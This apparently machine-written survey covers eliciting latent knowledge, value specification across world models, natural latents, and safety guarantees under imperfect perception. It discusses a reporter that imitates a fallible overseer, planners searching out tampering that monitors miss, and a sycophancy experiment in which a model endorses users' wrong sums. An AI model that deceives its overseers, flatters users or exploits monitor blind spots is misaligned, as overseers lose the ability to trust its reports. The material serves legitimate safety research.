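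The original model scored 82.0% when given the same unbiased instruction but none of the biased training, though it also refused more often. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the points lost to the biased training. A Claude model graded the answers, and a closely related Claude model wrote the training data, so the grades may favour Claude's style.

The other experiment was about agreeing with a user who adds two one-digit numbers. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which set the reward as follows:

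| User's sum | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |
| Right | "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

During training, s lay between 0.5 and 1.5. In deployment, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility. With this label, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages combine six training runs that worked well with three that failed.

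The rewards make this test easier than it appears. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong sum than by accepting it, so it could learn from direct feedback to be truthful under low labels and then continue the pattern down to zero. If s was spread evenly, a model without labels earned 1 on average for either verdict on a wrong sum, so it had no reason to learn the difference. The experiment never required the model to report a fact that every evaluator in training had missed.

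Several entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 prize proposed a similar idea, which was to train on a series of better and better evaluators and extrapolate to the truth. The prize results describe two ways this could fail. The model might learn to simulate an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in training but could still be fooled. Or it might learn the process that produced the labels, and behave unpredictably when it receives a label that process could never have produced. In the vault, a model trained with evaluators who have one, two and three cameras might treat "perfect evaluator" as someone with a hundred cameras, and a good enough fake would fool that person too.

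### From facts people can check to facts they cannot

Suppose a developer thinks a reporter is equally likely to be an honest translator or an evaluation simulator. The reporter then correctly answers 10,000 questions that the evaluator could also answer. This is strong evidence that the reporter is competent, but both kinds of reporter would have given the same answers, so the two are still equally likely.

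The experiments by Roger and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues are more informative, because the researchers knew answers that they withheld from training. A probe that learns from easy questions and succeeds on hard ones is not simulating someone who can answer only the easy ones. But it could be simulating someone who knows as much as the researchers, just as the thorough reporter in the vault matched the operator. If a method kept working as researchers widened the gap between the training labels and the test, that would be good reason to expect it to work somewhat beyond what they know. The existing evidence covers narrow gaps, mostly in small models, and facts that people already have words for.

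As in the 1,000-plan example, a stronger search makes the remaining errors matter more. Even if the reporter independently catches each tampering plan with 95% probability, a planner that considers 100 such plans has a 99% chance of finding at least one that the reporter misses.

As with combined safety tests, it also matters whether the reporter and the overseer make the same errors. Mallen and colleagues point out that a reporter no more accurate than the overseer can still help if it makes different mistakes, but a reporter that perfectly simulates the overseer makes the same ones.

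When the camera shows a diamond, the answer "gone" deserves more trust than "safe", because a reporter that simulates the overseer would never report a theft that the overseer cannot see. "Gone" therefore gives the overseer a reason to open the vault and look, even though some of these alarms will be false. The overseer learns very little from "safe" without separate evidence that the reporter is translating.

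## When the AI's model has no variable for what people value

The vault's predictor has to keep track of the diamond, but an AI's model may not represent other things that people care about. Even an honest reporter can only translate what the model represents, so it could not report on anything the model leaves out.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

A goal can lose its meaning when an AI improves its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

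The proposed solution is a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The agent then values a new state at the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

```
U_new(new state)  =  sum over old states of  φ(old state | new state) · U(old state)
```

To find φ, an algorithm also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get the same result as predicting directly with the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The algorithm adds up the mismatches and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

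In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best map that de Blanc found in ten runs. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal.

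| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The map gives that end more weight because the sensors can recognise it, though someone could argue that the agent should stop at the fourth location, where the goal used to be. With the other goal, the middle of the corridor is worth about half as much as the fourth location, although nobody decided that it should be.

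The algorithm chooses φ only by how well the models predict each other, not by what people value. Suppose the old model has separate states for the vase that the owner's mother made and a perfect copy, with values of 10 and 0. The new model has one state for both. If waiting is the only action, the best φ splits that state evenly between the two old states, so its value is 5. Other actions could change the split, but the new state would still have only one value, so the agent would lose nothing by swapping the vases.

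### Values about things people never observe

The programmers of the corridor agent knew which states its goal referred to. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are harder to specify because they depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. People infer the existence of trees, cars and friends from the light and sound they receive. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than to see a smile, since the smile may be forced. A person may also hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, though they will never find out.

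To act on a person's wish for a friend to be happy, an AI has to know what "my friend's happiness" refers to outside the person's head. It can't refer to a complete description of the physical world, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. It can't refer to the person's own estimate either, because then the AI could succeed by fooling them. If the AI adopts the person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly. But the AI's own model may have no variable for the friend's happiness.

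Wentworth considers several ways an AI could learn values from people. If the AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they will overlook an atrocity that the pictures leave out, and the AI may conclude that they only mind atrocities that reach the news. If it asks them to rank its actions, they may not understand them, just as a premodern person could not have judged genetic engineering. If it watches what they do, it cannot learn how much they value the happiness of people their choices cannot affect.

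Some variables in a person's model, such as the happiness of ghosts, probably refer to nothing. "Tree" is more likely to refer to something. Examining one tree gives information about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have a reason to notice the pattern.

### Rewards that take an experiment to measure

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, tries to avoid translation by defining rewards so that they apply in any model. One obstacle is that an unobservable reward can make learning impossible. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and both states look the same. The agent knows what the states are worth but not which button leads where. If both arrangements are equally likely, it can expect 0.5 per step however long it practices, while an agent that knew which button was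 which would get 1.

Kosoy's solution attaches rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent could go on to observe, for every way it could act. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. Rewards must also average by probability, so a state equivalent to a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B has a reward of 0.3 · R(A) + 0.7 · R(B).

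Kosoy proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, some experiment can estimate the reward without bias. The agent follows a procedure that eventually stops and yields a score, and the average score equals the reward of the state in which the procedure began. Running the experiment can reduce the reward. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but opening it makes the machinery ruin the paperclips, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from earlier tests.

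A further theorem limits how much reward the agent loses while it learns, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always sees a label for the current state.
- No mistake is irreversible.
- The experiment has a bounded expected length.

The label does not have to reveal the reward. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver but still have to test which metal is heavier. The assumption about mistakes is harder to meet because it rules out cases where the agent is destroyed. A bodyguard robot destroyed while blocking a bullet never observes whether the person survived. Kosoy suggests letting an outside adviser guide the agent past irreversible mistakes, but leaves the proof to future work.

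This approach can handle a friend's happiness if some possible test would distinguish it from a forced smile. It cannot handle a fact with no observable consequences, but that limitation seems reasonable. Choosing the reward is harder, because people can state what they value only in terms of their own model. Kosoy points out that there may be many ways to extend such a reward to states that their model leaves out.

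For example, suppose an AI describes a friend by two numbers, the probability x of smiling in company and the probability y of smiling alone. In the owner's simple model, x and y are always equal, and happiness is their common value. All of the following rewards agree with that model:

```
R  =  w · x  +  (1 − w) · y,     for any w between 0 and 1
```

A friend might always smile in company and never alone. The reward for this friend is w, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and no example from the owner's model can determine it. Kosoy considers choosing the extension with the shortest description, but the owner might not agree with it.

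Later research also studies rewards that an agent cannot always see. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that may need a person or a monitoring device to observe their reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) extends this work to problems with too many states to list in a table. These methods help when a correct reward exists but is sometimes hidden, but they do not address what the reward should refer to.

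### Concepts that different models must share

The hopeful answer to the pointers problem is that the world itself favours certain concepts, so different learners arrive at similar ones. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth describes abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this for two people, Alice and Bob, who explain the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, with different latent variables. The theorem has three conditions:

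- *Agreement:* Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation:* each person's latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so the two are independent once the variable is known.
- *Redundancy:* Alice's variable can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Whatever Bob's variable is, it then determines Alice's, because it accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, including Alice's variable. The temperature of a gas is the standard example. Someone can measure it from any sizeable part of the gas, and once they know it, one part gives them almost no further information about a distant part.

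Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since this trivially accounts for whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice's variable is then translatable only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂.

The theorem allows for approximation. Write H(A | B) for the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about A once B is known. Let ε_med be the error in Bob's mediation condition, and ε_red the largest uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing only one of the observations. Then

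```
H( Alice's variable | Bob's variable )   ≤   ε_med  +  2 · ε_red
```

Suppose every bias of a coin is equally likely, and someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is whether heads or tails won the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The second batch nearly always has the same winner as the first, and seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about who won the first. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair coin flip.

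A natural latent, meaning a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy, does not always exist. The error bound grows with the number of observations, although combining them into a few large groups reduces it. The condition that agents agree in their predictions is more fragile. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits of information about the channel and the second agent's contains none.

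Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair that constructs the latent in a particular way, but they call its general error bound mediocre. One reader suggested that two models trained on similar data may also differ less awkwardly than these agents. Other gaps remain. In an online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell withdrew a proof connecting probabilistic natural latents to the kind in the theorem because it had a fatal flaw. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes the theory for relying on too few examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics.

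### Do trained networks agree?

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Part of their evidence was that image and language models represent matching items more similarly as the models improve. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks larger can by itself inflate the similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but the models still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

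You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed up scale with the use of numerical distances. The local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global ones also depended on the distances between them. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counts how many links two models have in common. Larger models agreed more on this measure too, even after the same correction.

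The agreement was weaker when the distances had to match. You et al. used three levels of strictness, and at the middle one, a shared link loses almost two thirds of its weight if its lengths in the two models differ by just 1%. Weak agreement by such a strict standard is only weak evidence against the hopeful view, because an AI could recognise the same examples of happiness as people do without placing them at exactly the same distances. But two models that share a set of neighbours could still draw the boundary of the concept in different places.

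Even if a network has the right concept, developers still have to find it and make the AI's goal refer to it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that concepts are spread over many internal features, and that changing one feature often affects many concepts even in idealised settings. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that human languages, in turn, lack words for some concepts that models use, and that people will need to invent new words for them.

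### Unusual cases

Agreement on ordinary examples may be little help when an AI searches widely for the best outcome, because the search can reach cases where it is unclear how the shared concept applies. In the coin example, the 0.058 bits of uncertainty are an average over all biases, and most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, where either side is almost equally likely to win a batch. Someone who can choose the coin could pick one so close to fair that Bob's variable gives almost no information about Alice's.

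*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. On familiar materials, the better models had similar representations. On large molecules unlike those in most of the models' training data, nearly all the models performed poorly and their representations lost important information. By some overall measures, these representations were even more alike than those of familiar materials, because they lacked the same information. A developer who treated agreement between models as a sign of correctness would be most misled on these inputs. Edamadaka and colleagues recommend more varied training data, which should help, but a planner can still search for cases the data did not cover.

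How people's values extend to new cases may also depend on how human minds work. One reader of *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 progress report, argued that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts for people but less so for AIs. The reader added that the same could be true of how people would revise their values after reflection. Two minds could then agree on every familiar case of love and still disagree about a new one, without either making a factual mistake.

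*The Plan* suggests a reply. When gas molecules collide, any uncertainty about their motion grows until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. If the concept depends on the physical system rather than on the examples a learner happened to see, it should also apply to gases unlike any in the training data.

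This is convincing for a new container of gas that has settled, but an optimiser can change the conditions that made the concept natural. Suppose an AI has to make a room 20°C on average, and it heats one half to 40°C and cools the other to 0°C. The two halves now give different temperatures, so redundancy fails, and no single temperature describes the room. The friend who smiles only in company is a similar case, because the two kinds of evidence for happiness no longer agree.

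If separate pieces of evidence for a variable people value stop matching, an AI could treat that as a warning, pause, and ask people what they want in the new situation. This would catch the half-frozen room and the friend who never smiles when alone, but not a plan that changed all the evidence together, such as one that also made the friend smile when alone.

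## Safety guarantees that allow for estimation error

Engineers often have to control machines whose state they can only estimate. A common approach is to set a limit on how wrong the estimate can be, and then keep the machine at least that much further from danger.

### Braking early

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed v and can brake with deceleration a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 1 metre if v is 2 metres per second and a is 2 metres per second squared. If its distance estimate can be off by up to ε, it has to brake as soon as

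```
estimated distance  −  ε   ≤   v² / (2a)
```

With ε = 0.2 metres, the robot brakes at an estimated distance of 1.2 metres. The true distance is then between 1.0 and 1.4 metres, so the robot stops between 0 and 0.4 metres from the wall. It stays safe without knowing its exact position, but it cannot reliably reach a socket 0.1 metres from the wall.

The rule works only if ε is the largest error the estimator can make anywhere the robot might go. An estimator with an average error of one centimetre is still dangerous if it misses a glass door and reports the distance to the wall behind it.

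### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(s) extends the braking rule to other systems. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Let u be the control input, such as a motor command, and suppose h changes at the rate F(s) + G(s) · u. The controller may use only inputs that satisfy

```
F(s)  +  G(s) · u   ≥   −α( h(s) )
```

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system can therefore approach the boundary at h = 0 quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and it cannot cross.

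For a robot that can set its speed directly, h can be the distance to the wall. Then F is 0 and G is −1. If α(h) = h, the speed in metres per second can be at most the distance in metres.

This condition uses the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with an estimate ŝ, which a learned component computes from the observation o with an error of at most ε(o). The condition becomes

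```
F(ŝ)  +  G(ŝ) · u  −  ε(o) · ( L_F + L_α + L_G · |u| )   ≥   −α( h(ŝ) )
```

The constants L_F, L_α and L_G limit how fast F, α(h) and G can change between nearby states. Multiplying them by ε(o) gives the most that the estimation error could change each of these values. For the robot, L_F and L_G are 0 and L_α is 1, so its speed can be at most the estimated distance minus ε. If the estimated distance is 0.5 metres and ε is 0.2, the limit is 0.3 metres per second. In other systems, the term with |u| discourages strong inputs, whose effects are harder to predict when the state is uncertain.

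If the controller can always satisfy this condition, and its inputs vary smoothly enough, the system never leaves the safe set. The proof assumes that the system's dynamics are known. It also makes two assumptions about perception:

- Each state always produces the same observation, and no two states produce the same one.
- The error is at most ε(o) in every safe state.

The first assumption rules out both noise and aliasing, so the theorem would not apply to a vase with a crack at the back. The second requires worst-case accuracy, like the conditions on the evaluator's belief matrix and on the verifier in the monitoring game. Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning analyses usually deal with average error instead. Under a simplified model of learning, they calculate how many training examples the estimator needs near each state, and it needs more where the safety margin is small.

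They tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. When they shifted the tilt reading by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier controller left the safe set, while the robust one stayed inside it. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. In that run, the largest actual error was 0.201, slightly above the maximum of 0.2 that the robust controller assumed, so the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply.

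### Shields under imperfect perception

A *shield* is a filter that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. Many shields look up which actions are safe in the current state, so they depend on identifying that state correctly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that uses a set of possible states instead. It builds the set with conformal prediction, a method that makes the set contain the true state with a given probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

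The 95% guarantee holds for new cases that resemble the calibration data, but a shield changes which states the agent visits. Suppose an aircraft's perception system produces a set of possible states that includes the true one 99% of the time near the centreline of a taxiway and 60% of the time near the edge. If 10% of the calibration images come from near the edge and the rest from near the centreline, the overall rate is 95.1%. If a policy spends half its time near the edge, the rate falls to 79.5%. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeatedly collecting new data with the shielded agent, but leave open whether this would restore the guarantee. Their proof of safety over many steps covers only agents that see the true state.

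Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, handle this change by measuring perception errors separately for each state. The edge still has a high error rate, but visiting it more often does not change that rate. Their shield works as follows:

1. Before deployment, labelled data give a range for the probability of each observation in each state.
2. After each observation, the shield calculates a set that contains every belief about the current state consistent with those ranges.
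3. It allows an action only if, under every belief in the set, the action has at least a probability β of being safe.

In a two-state example, suppose a path is either clear or blocked, and the shield starts with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 that it is clear. A sensor reports "clear" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the path is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. After one such report, the probability that the path is clear is between

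```
0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4)  =  0.54     and     0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2)  =  0.87
```

At β = 0.6, a shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and let the agent proceed, while the cautious shield uses 0.54 and blocks the agent.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each setting. In one, an aircraft follows a taxiway for 20 steps using a noisy learned perception system. In another, an agent avoids obstacles for 25 steps in a grid with 50 states but only three possible observations. An agent counts as stuck when the shield blocks every action. The table gives each shield's results at the β with the fewest failures.

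| What the shield uses | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| The history, with one best-guess belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| The history, with all beliefs in the set | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Considering the whole set of beliefs reduced failures but made the agent get stuck more often. Getting stuck is usually better than failing, because an aircraft can stop and call for help, but few people would use a system that gets stuck in 80% of runs. In a pole-balancing task with 82 states, where observations almost identified the state, every shield that could run finished about 97–99% of runs safely. The cautious shield was too slow to use on that task.

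The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. If every allowed action has at least a probability β of being safe in the true state, and such actions keep the system safe for one more step with probability at least γ, then

```
probability of staying safe for H steps   ≥   (β · γ)^H
```

The guarantee holds as long as the true observation probabilities lie within the ranges estimated from data. In the experiments, γ was 1. With β = 0.95, the highest value tested, the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure over 20 steps of taxiing is only 36%, while the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs. Guaranteeing 99% would require β to be about 0.9995, and the shield would probably block nearly every action.

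### Small errors over many steps

Small risks add up over many steps, as the shutdown detector's false alarms did. If a safety condition holds with probability 0.999 at each step, and failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

```
1  −  0.999^1000   ≈   0.63
```

A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. To keep the total risk of failure over those steps at 1%, it could fail at only about one step in 100,000. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence would require about 300,000 labelled tests without a failure, all under the conditions of actual use.

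The 63% is an upper limit even if failures at different steps are not independent, provided that the risk at each step is at most 0.001 whatever has happened before. An average of 0.001 over past data does not ensure this, because the robot may judge distances correctly for months and then misjudge every one during an hour of evening glare.

A policy can also favor situations where the estimator fails, as the planner did in the 1,000-plan example. Suppose a distance estimator is accurate on 99.9% of test images but overestimates the distance to a glass door. A robot rewarded for fast deliveries may learn that its shield lets it drive faster near the door and start taking that route. The estimator could then be wrong at nearly every step along that stretch.

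Measuring errors separately for each state helps only if the states are detailed enough. Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing model has 16 states, each covering many different camera images. A policy that favoured the most misleading images within a state would change that state's error rate. Their hardest tests used observation probabilities that made the agent fail more often but stayed within the estimated ranges.

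With a true worst-case bound, no policy can lead to an error larger than the bound. But finite data can support such a bound only with an assumption about what happens between the tested states. In their learning model, Dean and colleagues assume that the error at a state is limited by how many training examples lie nearby.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving much more capable AI systems guarantees of this kind. They argue that testing can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. Their proposal has three components:

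- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

In an autonomous car, for example, the specification could contain traffic rules and the world model could describe other drivers, the weather and the car's own parts. A runtime monitor would check whether the model's assumptions still held, and the car would switch to a backup plan if they did not.

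The verifier's proof applies to the world model, so its value depends on how well that model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model, from a trained black-box simulator to models that experts have fully audited and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. They also consider how to include the model's errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The possible error accumulates over steps, as before, and using the bound still requires someone to determine ε.

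Safety guarantees also depend on the true state through their specifications. Some proposed specifications use neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. A proof that a robot never harms anyone would then depend on a learned component that recognises harm. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm will be incomplete.

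### Does the model match the world?

Critics have focused on the accuracy of the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers must then show that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

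Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars as an example. Engineers verified that certain bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the initial state of a complicated system, such as a human body, to predict what will happen to it.

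Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be vague as long as it is correct. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof without giving the exact temperature. The braking rule does the same by treating the distance as a range. This is a good answer to the demand for perfect data, but the range still has to contain the true value. A range wide enough to guarantee this may rule out every useful action, as happened with some of the shields.

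The disagreement over machines that make DNA shows that the specification affects both how hard safety is to check and which harms the check covers. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting any virus that might. This is much easier to check, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies and would not cover every kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could also use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

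Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, suggests in a comment on Ammann's essay that the machine should make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The machine can then check a sequence against the list without predicting anything about the human body. People still have to decide which sequences are safe, but they can do so before the AI asks for one.

Ammann also relies on monitors and backup controllers. The main controller may take any action as long as the backup could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead. In the wall example, the backup is the brakes. Shorter proofs are easier to produce, but the risks still accumulate for a robot that needs 1,000 of them in a row. A monitor that caught 99% of errors in time would reduce the risk per step from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the risk over 1,000 steps from 63% to about 1%. But if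 the monitor uses the same camera as the controller, it may miss the errors that the camera causes.

Monitoring seems useful even with a safety guarantee, though one commenter objects that a real guarantee would make it pointless. The guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can detect when some of them fail. But it cannot detect a failure that produces the observations the model predicts, such as a theft that leaves the camera image unchanged.

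Dalrymple and colleagues argue more broadly that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This may be right, but the accurate model could be inside the AI, in a form people cannot audit. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs states them openly. Stating the assumptions makes them easier to examine but doesn't make them more likely to be true.

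### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described in this literature is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, now the programme's director, judges timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and will run until the end of 2027.

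Its first focus is cybersecurity, where the link between model and world is comparatively strong because a program's state is already digital. In an earlier US programme, verified software components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such proofs used to take too much human work for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will need better tools for checking them. The programme aims to extend the method to energy grids, transport and medical devices, where the state has to come from physical sensors.
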